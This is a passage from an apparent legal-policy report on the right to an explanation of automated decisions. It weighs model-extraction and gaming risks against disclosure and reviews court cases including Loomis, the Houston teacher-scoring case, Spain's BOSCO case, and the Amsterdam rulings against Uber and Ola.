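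More complicated models take more work to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method that exactly reproduces decision trees, which sort cases through a series of cut-offs, and forests made of many such trees. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of cut-offs on each signal, so ten cut-offs on each of five signals could require on the order of 100,000 queries. An approximate copy takes fewer. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, cites a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a standard income dataset after 1,000 counterfactual queries.

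An explanation that only ranks the most important factors seems to reveal far less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took an existing model-copying attack and replaced the rankings it relied on with random choices. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, the copies were on average just as good. One popular explanation tool also returned numerical ranges that did help, but the attacker could calculate equally useful ranges from a small sample of similar data. The attacker got most of what it needed from 100 to 1,000 freely chosen queries, each answered with a probability.

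These results cover two common explanation tools, used on models that work with tables of data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes more broadly that explanations can make copying more effective and reduce the number of queries it takes. Both findings can be true, because counterfactuals, unlike rankings of factors, show where a model's decision boundary lies.

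### How much would drivers' explanations give away?

Drivers can't submit made-up records to a fraud system. Their explanations cover real events, usually after a refusal or a closure. Samira's explanation would name two signals, her long delay and the earlier ones that month, but not their weights. Even if she also knew her score of 0.71, she would have only one equation for a formula that might contain 50 unknown weights. The platform would reveal much more if it listed each signal's exact contribution or gave her a precise counterfactual covering all 50 signals.

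The platforms have a better case about unions, which could pool thousands of explanations. BDK Advokati describes Uber's software as detecting fraud with dozens of rules. Suppose there are 60, and a union collects 5,000 explanations, each naming the rule and the driver's own figure. It would have an average of about 83 cases per rule. If one rule applies to delays of more than ten minutes, and the delays in those cases are spread evenly between 10 and 40 minutes, the shortest will on average be only about 20 seconds over the limit, so the union would know the threshold almost exactly. Making the explanations vaguer might not prevent this, because drivers could look up the delay in their own trip records.

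The estimate holds only if the rules are simple and stay the same while the union collects its cases. In a model that combines many signals, no signal has a single cut-off. Pooled cases would also come mostly from drivers the platform had acted against. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) explains that copies tend to put the boundary in the wrong place when explanations come from only one side of it. Otto and colleagues show that even an arbitrary set of answers settles the outcome for some other cases, such as those lying between known refusals, without revealing the weights. A union could therefore learn to predict some closures without being able to rebuild the system.

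A competitor has easier ways to study prices than using someone's right of access. Schröder and colleagues got their 28 million estimates from an interface that Uber provided, but they noted that details of the surge algorithm were still unavailable.

### The duty to design for disclosure

Critics of the security argument also ask why a company built a system that a lawful disclosure could compromise. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to design their processing so that it complies with the regulation and protects people's rights. In their opinion on the social network X, Irion and colleagues infer from this that X must build its moderation systems so that revealing a few parameters doesn't cause large-scale harm. Otherwise, they argue, a company could escape scrutiny by deliberately choosing a system that is easy to abuse.

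Article 25 takes account of cost and technical feasibility, so it doesn't require a fraud-detection system that is impossible to game. But it gives a court reason to ask what the platform has tried. Viktor's platform could check for things that are hard to fake. Wang and Fielbaum point to earlier studies that propose price floors, bonuses and freeze periods to counter log-offs. These remedies make gaming less profitable, so they don't depend on drivers not knowing how the system works.

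Irion and colleagues also reply directly to X's warning that bad actors would exploit access to its logs. They argue that:

- A wrongdoer who asks for a log has to identify himself, and X can refuse or limit a suspicious request.
- Working out the detection logic would take repeated, large-scale analysis, and information only a few months old may already be out of date.
- Users can often test whether X has restricted a post or account simply by looking.

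They contrast the log with a case in which a customer of the bank Bunq wanted the reasoning behind a block on his account. They accept that requests for more detail about how a decision was made generally carry a higher risk of evasion.

They also point out that X took only 1,506 moderation actions in the Netherlands on legal grounds in the six months to March 2025, compared with about 4.5 million under its own rules. This weakens X's claim that it is protecting criminal investigations. The figures are less informative about whether disclosure would help users game the system, because about 97% of the actions under X's own rules concerned spam and platform manipulation, where evasion is a constant problem.

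Their reply applies only partly to ride-hailing. Drivers have usually proved their identity already, so having to prove it again would deter few of them, and fake trips bring in money directly. But a driver with a verified account has more to lose than a spammer who can open another one.

### Which details carry the risk?

The risk of cheating or copying depends on how precise the disclosed information is, how easily a driver can change what the system measures, and how many answers someone can collect.

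| Detail | Use to someone who wants to cheat | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| A driver's own trip records | Very little | Very little |
| The main reasons for one decision | Little from one driver, but potentially a lot from thousands if the system uses simple cut-offs | Little |
| A general list of factors | Little, unless it includes an unexpected signal that is cheap to fake | Little, unless it includes a signal rivals haven't thought of |
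| Exact weights and current thresholds | High for signals that are cheap to fake, low for those that are costly | High |
| Unlimited test queries with exact scores | High | High |

A threshold also becomes less useful to cheats once the platform replaces it. If Samira's platform has since changed its fraud software, it could tell her the threshold it applied to her and still keep the current one secret.

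## What did courts decide when public bodies relied on secret systems?

People have also challenged secret software that public authorities used. They could rely on two kinds of law that a driver suing a private company cannot. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, which usually means that the state must give its reasons and a fair chance to answer them. Freedom of information laws let a person ask a public body for documents it holds, even if it has made no decision about that person.

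### Loomis: a risk score with a warning label

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with a group of similar people, and it rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

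Northpointe called COMPAS a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the score's accuracy without the weights. Because he asked for a new sentencing hearing rather than the code, the judges did not have to decide whether COMPAS was legally a trade secret, and they took Northpointe's description as given.

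In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis without a dissent. In an earlier US Supreme Court case, a death sentence had rested partly on a report the defence had not fully seen, but Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including one showing that police had arrested him 12 times. He could have corrected any mistakes or argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

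This reasoning deals with the inputs but not the calculation. Loomis could have shown that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, but not that the program gave arrests too much weight. Secrecy also hampered the court. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or merely compared men with other men, and the court approved the use of gender without settling the question. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining the system.

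The court did restrict the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must carry a written warning, which covers these points:

- Northpointe has invoked secrecy to withhold how the program works.
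- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this warning knows to be careful but still can't tell whether a particular score is too high. Loomis's sentence stood because the sentencing judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process rights. On 26 June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

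### Houston: scores that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS, which compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. For example, a teacher whose pupils' progress was 3 points below the average would score −2.14 if the standard error was 1.4, but only −1.88 if it was 1.6. A small mistake in the data could therefore move someone into the lowest group.

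The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores. SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the scores. An expert for the teachers had much more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still couldn't reproduce the results. The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

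The teachers' union sued, and the district asked the court to dismiss the claims before trial. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on that request in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (United States District Court, Southern District of Texas, 2017). He first found that most of the teachers had property that due process could protect, because the law treats a job as property while a fixed contract lasts, or if the employer can end it only for good cause. He then considered whether the teachers could properly contest a dismissal. Under earlier rulings, a school district must explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

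Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court ruled that the controllers had been denied due process because the laboratory samples no longer existed and could not be retested. Smith concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. A teacher could not do this with only a list of her own pupils, because her score also depended on everyone else's data and on whether the software worked correctly.

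Smith decided only that the due process claim could go to trial; he didn't ban secret scoring. He dismissed three other claims, including one that the system was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also accepted that the teachers couldn't force SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but wrote that if a secret system is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it.

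The case never went to trial, and SAS kept its method secret. The district settled, according to the national teachers' union AFT, and agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs. According to a statement that the education historian Ravitch (2017) reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district could no longer use the scores to dismiss teachers because it had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

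### BOSCO: release of the code

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Suppliers enter an applicant's details into a government program called BOSCO and must follow its result, a green or red flag. The program gives no specific reason for a refusal. Civio, a non-profit group that monitors public institutions, said that BOSCO had wrongly turned down widows and had asked large families for a consent the rules did not require. Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The group blamed the software, but also the complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals.

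In 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, and two courts upheld that decision. The government claimed copyright and warned that attackers could study the code for flaws and reach connected databases, which included records of disability and gender violence. It did not rely on a supplier's trade secret, since it had written the program itself.

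Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), holding that an exception to freedom of information applies only if the refusal is justified and proportionate. The judges reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and that this purpose matters much less when the state writes a program to carry out its public duties. A ban on sharing the code, or a duty of confidentiality, could reduce the risk of misuse.

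The security argument was more serious, and the judges accepted that disclosure could make flaws more dangerous. But the government's experts had said the same of any program, so on that reasoning nobody could obtain a public body's source code. Independent reviewers might also find flaws before attackers did, and the government had already published the code of its Covid tracing app. The judges did not think the documents Civio already had were enough, because a specification describes what a program should do, and Civio wanted to know whether BOSCO applied the legal rules correctly.

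The court said that transparency may "on occasion" require disclosing source code, so the decision doesn't apply to every government program. It stressed that BOSCO decides on help for poor households, gives no reasons and has no independent supervisor. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, calls this way of weighing interests "nothing new under the sun". The judges also rejected Civio's argument that the code was in effect a legal rule and so could not have copyright. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) is closer to Civio's position and argues that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations because both settle decisions in advance.

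Although Civio won, it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year.

### Why the remedies differed

Loomis wanted to be sentenced without regard to the score, the teachers wanted an order against using scores to end their contracts, and Civio wanted a document. A government can cure a due process violation by no longer relying on the secret system, so the person affected may win without learning anything about how it works, whereas the remedy under freedom of information law is disclosure.

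Loomis and the teachers both challenged a company's secret score under the same constitutional clause. The cases differed mainly in how much the score had counted. Loomis's judge gave other reasons for the sentence, whereas Houston had made low scores a reason for ending contracts. Smith described COMPAS as a "non-determinative factor" when he cited the Wisconsin case. This distinction gives public bodies an incentive to have an official add other reasons to whatever the software recommends. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions give platforms a similar incentive.

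In the Spanish case, it mattered that the state owned the code. Spain's freedom of information law also protects economic and commercial interests, so a private supplier that owned the code could have argued that rivals would copy it. The court would then have had to weigh a stronger interest in secrecy than the state's copyright.

### Should trade secrets have a privilege in court?

Many American states have a trade secret privilege, which lets a company withhold relevant evidence unless the other side shows a need for it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not apply this privilege in criminal cases. She pointed out that defendants are not competitors and that judges can already refuse irrelevant requests or issue protective orders, which limit who may see the evidence and how they may use it. The privilege is also hard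 for defendants to overcome, because they have to explain why they need evidence they haven't seen.

Companies reply that outsiders can test a program without reading its code. A California appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a murder case involving the DNA analysis program TrueAllele. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, said that scientists could check its reliability on samples for which they already knew the correct result. Such tests can measure how often a program goes wrong but may miss a fault that affects only unusual samples like the defendant's. Later, in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its code to the defence.

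Companies also worry that a protective order could fail to keep their secrets, and they may stop selling to public bodies if courts offer less protection. That would be a loss if their software is better than the alternatives. But a government that would need a supplier's secret to defend its decisions could demand access when it signs the contract, before it uses the software in decisions about people's liberty or jobs.

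Abolishing the privilege would not have solved the problem in every case. Loomis did not ask for the code. The expert in the Houston case saw some of that system's code and still couldn't reproduce the scores, which suggests that a useful inspection also requires the data and a working copy of the system.

### What a driver can use against a private platform

If Samira worked for a public bus company in Texas that could dismiss her only for good cause, and it sacked her over a supplier's secret fraud score, she could make the Houston teachers' argument. She can't make it against a ride-hailing platform, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts the state, not private companies. If an American city took away her taxi licence because of the platform's score, she might have a due process claim against the city.

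Freedom of information laws have the same gap. Civio could ask for BOSCO because a ministry held it, but Samira can't use these laws to demand files that only the platform holds. They can help her if the platform has sent records to a public authority, as Uber and Lyft did in Seattle, though the authority is unlikely to have her fraud score or the code behind it.

Data protection law applies to both public and private systems. In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which Samira could also invoke against a private platform. The remedy is more limited than the one Civio won because, as the Tribunal Supremo noted, the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision differs from a duty to hand over source code.

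Labour law also applies to private companies, and it can entitle workers' representatives, as well as individuals, to information. In July 2025 another Spanish court, the Audiencia Nacional, ruled that Foundever must inform its workers' representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and breaks. A ride-hailing platform may argue that its drivers are self-employed and therefore not covered by rules written for employees.

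## What did the Dutch courts order Uber and Ola to disclose?

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to tell a group of drivers which factors their software used in automated decisions, and roughly how much each factor counted. The order covered pay, the allocation of trips, ratings, fraud scores and, for three drivers, the closure of their accounts. It did not cover source code. It took the drivers almost three years to obtain the order, and six months later a judge found that Uber still hadn't explained two of the closures.

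### Why British drivers went to Amsterdam

The first group of British drivers sued Uber in July 2020 after it gave them less data than they had asked for. In October four more drivers, three British and one Portuguese, sued over closed accounts, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). They argued that an algorithm had dismissed them and that European law required a human to intervene first. A third case, against Ola, concerned access to data. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, the former Uber drivers who won the UK Supreme Court case on drivers' employment rights in February 2021, led the litigation (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

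The drivers sued in Amsterdam because, according to their union, ADCU, both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. The GDPR lets people sue a controller in any EU country where it has an establishment, so drivers who worked in Britain and Portugal could sue in the Netherlands.

Uber told DutchNews.nl (2020) that it had answered the drivers' earlier requests and heard nothing more until the lawsuit. It said it could not provide some data, such as data that don't exist or whose disclosure would infringe another person's rights. In the deactivation case, it said that people had taken part in the decisions. The companies also accused the drivers of abusing the right of access because they sought it for purposes other than checking their data. The district court rejected that defence, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

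### March 2021: more data, little explanation

The Amsterdam District Court decided the three cases on 11 March 2021. It ordered the companies to give drivers a good deal of data about themselves, but required only one explanation of how software had reached a decision.

Uber had shown drivers only an average of the ratings from their last 500 trips. The court ordered it to disclose the ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers. Samira, the invented driver, would see that someone gave her three stars, but not that it was Lena. Uber could also protect passengers by blurring where trips began and ended in the records it gave drivers, as Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported.

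Ola had to disclose the "fraud probability" profile and the "earnings profile" that it kept on each driver. Drivers can't easily ask for such profiles because the company creates them and drivers may not know they exist. A press report on the litigation, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said more generally that workers often can't see enough of a platform's data processing to know what to request.

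The only explanation the court ordered concerned money that Ola had deducted from a driver's earnings. The court found that software had made the deduction without human involvement. This made it an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, so Ola had to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. Fountain Court Chambers described the March judgments as the first in the world on the right to an explanation under the GDPR.

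The drivers failed to get an explanation of batched matching and upfront pricing because the judges were not persuaded that these systems had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The drivers' organisations complained to Computer Weekly that they now had to prove they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency about them. This is hard to prove because a driver sees only the offer on the screen, while the company holds the records that would show how the software produced that offer and how much the software affects the driver's income over a year.

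The drivers with closed accounts also lost their main argument, that the rules on automated decisions applied to the deactivations. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated the facts using internal protocols and its own experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted on this basis that there had been "meaningful human intervention". WageIndicator's *March 2021* likewise reports that the employees' final decision took the deactivations outside the rules. Uber had to disclose data about the alleged fraud, so that a driver could check the accusation for factual mistakes, but it did not have to explain how its software had flagged the driver.

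### A default judgment that went the other way

About two weeks earlier, the same court had ruled that Uber's deactivation of other drivers did breach Article 22. The Dutch law professor Zwenne (2022) dates that judgment to 24 February 2021, although UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) gives 14 April. The court treated the dismissals as decisions based solely on automated processing. It ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week and to pay €3,536.89 in costs.

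The two results contradict each other less than they appear to, because Uber had not defended the February case, and a Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded. The judge therefore heard nothing about a specialised team or a unanimous decision by two employees. The drivers in that case won their accounts back, but the ruling is weak evidence of what a court would think of Uber's review process after hearing both sides. The appeal in the defended cases is much better evidence.

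### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments. The case about access to Uber's data (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) involved six drivers, the case about the deactivations (number 796) involved four, and the case against Ola (number 804) involved three.

In the deactivation case, Uber again described a two-stage process, in which its fraud software, ERAF, applied its rules to drivers' data and two members of the operational risk team then decided what to do. According to BDK Advokati, internal protocols required the employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

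The appeal judges asked for evidence that the employees had done this for the drivers in court, and found very little. Uber did not show how the employees had influenced the outcome, and it had not contacted three of the four drivers or given them another chance to put their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the employees worked remotely, in an office in Kraków, and that Uber had not made their qualifications and level of knowledge clear. The court concluded that the employees' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the three closures were solely automated decisions. They had legal consequences, because Uber ended its contracts with the drivers, and a significant effect, because the drivers could no longer work through the app.

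The court was applying guidelines, revised by EU data protection authorities in 2018, that require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The district court had accepted Uber's description of its procedure as enough, but the Court of Appeal wanted proof that the procedure had worked. Uber could have offered stronger evidence, such as the reviewers' notes on each driver or figures showing how often they cleared someone the software had flagged. It would be hard to call their work a formality if they had cleared 30 out of every 100 drivers, but a protocol telling them to think independently would count for much less if they had cleared none.

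Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It pointed out that the lower court had accepted its account, and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. The orders did bind Uber only towards the drivers who had sued, but the reasoning has had a wider effect. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in 2026, it also treated deactivations as automated decisions, citing what CNIL's *Automated decisions* calls a complete absence of human intervention.

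### Why one driver lost

Uber said that it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court thought the interview made real human involvement sufficiently plausible. The driver had also received a message describing the behaviour that led to the closure, while Uber's messages to the other three gave no details of the alleged breach.

This driver lost two claims because of the interview. The closure was not a solely automated decision, so it did not breach Article 22. The court also found insufficient proof that Uber had wrongly refused the driver's request for information.

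Suppose an employee phones Samira after her fraud score reaches 0.71, and she explains that roadworks delayed her. If the employee checks a map before deciding, she has had a real chance to change the result. But if the employee follows the score regardless of her explanation, the call has changed nothing, even though it could help the platform argue that it owes her no explanation. A court that treats an interview as evidence of human involvement therefore also needs to find out what the interviewer did with the answers. In the Uber case, the driver did not dispute that the interview took place, and BDK Advokati's account does not indicate that the judges examined how it affected the decision.

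### Small decisions that add up

Closing an account matters to a driver, but Uber had a better argument about pay and matching. Each offer concerns only one trip, and a driver who dislikes it can wait for another. This argument had succeeded in 2021.

The Court of Appeal held that the offers, taken together, affected drivers considerably, TaxiPoint reports. Uber applies dynamic pricing to every passenger, so a driver faces a series of decisions that together determine what he or she can earn. Samira might not mind one offer that was €1.40 below a published tariff, but the same shortfall on 40 trips a week would cost her €56.

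Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues from this and other European cases that a sequence of automated steps can together amount to a significant decision when their combined effect on someone's livelihood is large enough. He would include cases in which a system flags or downranks people and so reduces their future opportunities, but not those in which it merely fails to select a person for one transaction. Under this distinction, Samira would have no complaint if the software sent Piotr to Tom because Piotr was closer, but she might have one if it regularly put her behind other drivers because of her ratings. She cannot tell which is happening until the platform explains the matching.

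The court found that Uber had profiled its drivers and ordered it to disclose internal driver profiles and the performance tags attached to them. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said the judgments had classified five processes as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts for suspected fraud.

The two courts' orders compare as follows.

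| System | The company's answer | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's batched matching | A general description of the data involved; trade secrecy | No explanation | An explanation of how Uber uses automated decisions and profiling to allocate trips |
| Uber's upfront pricing | A general description of the data involved; trade secrecy | No explanation | An explanation of how Uber uses drivers' data and profiling to set pay and prices |
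| Uber's ratings | An average of the last 500 trips | Ratings for individual trips, without identifying passengers | Information on the logic behind the ratings |
| Ola's fraud probability score | Disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade detection | The profile | Meaningful information about how Ola uses the score in automated decisions |
| Ola's earnings profile | Disclosure could harm trade secrets | The profile | Meaningful information about how Ola uses the profile in automated decisions |
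| Uber's deactivations | Employees made the decision; anti-fraud methods are secret | Data about the alleged fraud | An explanation for three of the four drivers |

WageIndicator reports that, in the case about access to its data, Uber had one month from formal service of the order to comply or face a penalty. Uber had supplied information as PDF documents, but the court held that a PDF is not the "structured, common, and machine-readable" form people are entitled to when they want to transfer their data elsewhere. A driver can read a list of trips in a PDF, but a union comparing the pay of several hundred drivers would first have to extract the figures from every file.

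### How the court answered the secrecy argument

To keep its anti-fraud methods secret, Uber relied on the GDPR's exception for the rights of others. The Court of Appeal ruled that this exception limits only the right to receive a copy of personal data. It does not apply to a person's right to know about automated decisions and receive meaningful information about their logic, which comes from a different part of Article 15.

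The companies could still invoke secrecy under Article 41 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR. It allows a company to refuse an access request to protect the rights and freedoms of others, but only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that in all three cases the court found a total refusal neither necessary nor proportionate, because Uber and Ola had withheld everything about the logic of their systems when they could have protected their secrets by withholding part of it. According to BDK Advokati, Uber had not argued in the deactivation case that a complete refusal met the test.

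Proportionality also depends on the harm that secrecy causes. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports that the court weighed the companies' position against how unexplained automated dismissals and penalties affected workers. On this reasoning, the companies would have lost even if every fraud rule had been a valuable trade secret.

The court said the companies had to disclose the factors they had taken into account and their respective "weighting" at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The phrase about factors and weights comes from the European guidelines, which describe these details as general information that should also help someone challenge a decision.

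Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR requires companies to explain how a system works in general or why it made a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that companies need only describe in advance how the system generally works. Other scholars replied that people have a right to contest automated decisions and can't do so without knowing the grounds. Metikoš thinks the Amsterdam court sided with the second group, because it required that drivers be able to understand the reasons for what had happened to them.

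Under this formula, Samira's platform could tell her that the length of her delay counted most towards her fraud score, and that her earlier delays counted a little over half as much. She would then know to produce evidence of the roadworks. The explanation would not give her the exact weights or the threshold, so it would not help her much if the platform had made an arithmetic mistake. Mike, discussing research by Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, notes that this sort of selective disclosure can make it harder to find bias or error in a system.

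The court did not specify how precise the weighting should be. A platform might group twenty signals under "unusual route" and give one figure for the group, and a driver could object that this hides the signal that mattered. Sweden's data protection authority required more specific disclosure when it fined Klarna Bank in 2022. According to Mike, it said a lender must disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal, as well as the types of data it uses. That is reasonable for a rule such as "we refuse applicants under 18". But disclosing the equivalent for fraud checks might require a ride-hailing platform to reveal thresholds that it can keep secret under the Amsterdam formula.

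The Court of Justice has since ruled on trade secrets and explanations for the whole EU in the Austrian credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet*.

### Why the right stopped at automated decisions

The drivers also argued that they should receive explanations when a person made a decision with the help of software. The court refused to read Article 15(1)(h) so broadly. The article entitles people to know about automated decisions and profiling, with a reference to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, and to learn about the logic involved "at least in those cases". The judges accepted that the Dutch wording, taken literally, could include partly automated decisions. But they preferred the English and French versions, which they read as referring to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

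Metikoš, who later co-wrote the expert opinion in the case against X, disputes each step of this reasoning. He argues that the English and French texts are just as ambiguous, because "at least in those cases" could refer to automated decision-making in general. The judges had also argued that the reference to Article 22 can't merely explain the word "profiling", because Article 22(4) never mentions profiling. He answers that the heading of Article 22 does mention it, and that paragraph 4 doesn't mention solely automated decisions either, so the argument also undermines the court's own reading. Finally, he notes that the European guidelines confirm a right to information about solely automated decisions but don't say that people lack this right in other cases.

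He concedes that the provision is unclear enough to make the court's view understandable. His stronger objection is that, in practice, an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human signs off, and the person affected needs an explanation just as much as if the decision were fully automated. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

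The court's position has some merit, because employers and public bodies use software in some way for most of their decisions, and a duty to explain the logic of every spreadsheet would be burdensome. The duty to explain also supports the right to contest a decision, which Article 22 gives people when the decision is solely automated. But the narrow reading gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who changes very little. A driver then has to argue about the quality of the review before getting any explanation, and the company holds most of the evidence about the review.

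A later Court of Justice ruling, from December 2023, has reduced this problem. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used. Mike concludes from the ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if it largely shapes what happens next. A driver could therefore argue that the fraud score was the real decision if reviewers almost always followed it. According to Mike, national courts still disagree about whether the right to an explanation extends beyond solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2025) still maintains that the text allows the broader reading.

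### Uber's answer, and the penalty

Uber responded to the April order by sending the drivers more information about the human review, which it considered relevant because it still held that people had made the decisions. But the Court of Appeal had already dismissed that review as symbolic and asked for the logic of the automated part. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber provided nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the software's logic. It also continued to argue that disclosing more would endanger its security and trade secrets.

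On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel rejected Uber's renewed claim that the decisions had not been automated. She wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model, but she made no finding that it was. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that Uber had adequately explained its decision about another driver.

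The judge ordered Uber to pay the two drivers the €584,000 it had forfeited, equal to 146 days of a penalty that was growing by €4,000 a day. The judge refused to suspend or cap the penalty, reasoning that a high and unlimited one could give Uber enough incentive to obey. But a full year of refusal would cost only €1.46 million, which a company of Uber's size might consider a reasonable price for keeping its fraud system secret.

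An Uber spokesperson replied that specially trained safety teams had reviewed the drivers' accounts when the system flagged them, and that the court had confirmed this. Uber had lost in April because it had not shown what difference those teams made, and the reply did not address this.

By the October judgment, the two drivers had received descriptions of a human review but no explanation of why the software had singled them out. It is unclear from the public record whether Uber later explained this or paid the full penalty. The orders on pay and matching applied only to the drivers who had sued, so other drivers could not enforce them. In its 2026 collective claim, WIE International again argues that Uber's automated pay-setting and trip allocation break Article 22, this time on behalf of drivers across Europe.

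## How must a court weigh a trade secret against a right to an explanation?

The Amsterdam judges who ruled against Uber and Ola in 2023 used a Dutch statute to decide how far secrecy could limit an explanation. Austrian law normally let a company refuse an access request if answering it would endanger a trade secret. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds courts in every member state, held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion of that kind. It also explained what people are entitled to learn about an automated decision, and who decides when a company claims the information is secret.

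### A phone contract for €10 a month

The 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns a woman identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent.

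It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency still sent nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to act on it, the city replied that the agency had already met its obligations. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert listed:

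- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, whether a 31-year-old and a 39-year-old count alike).

To let CK check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

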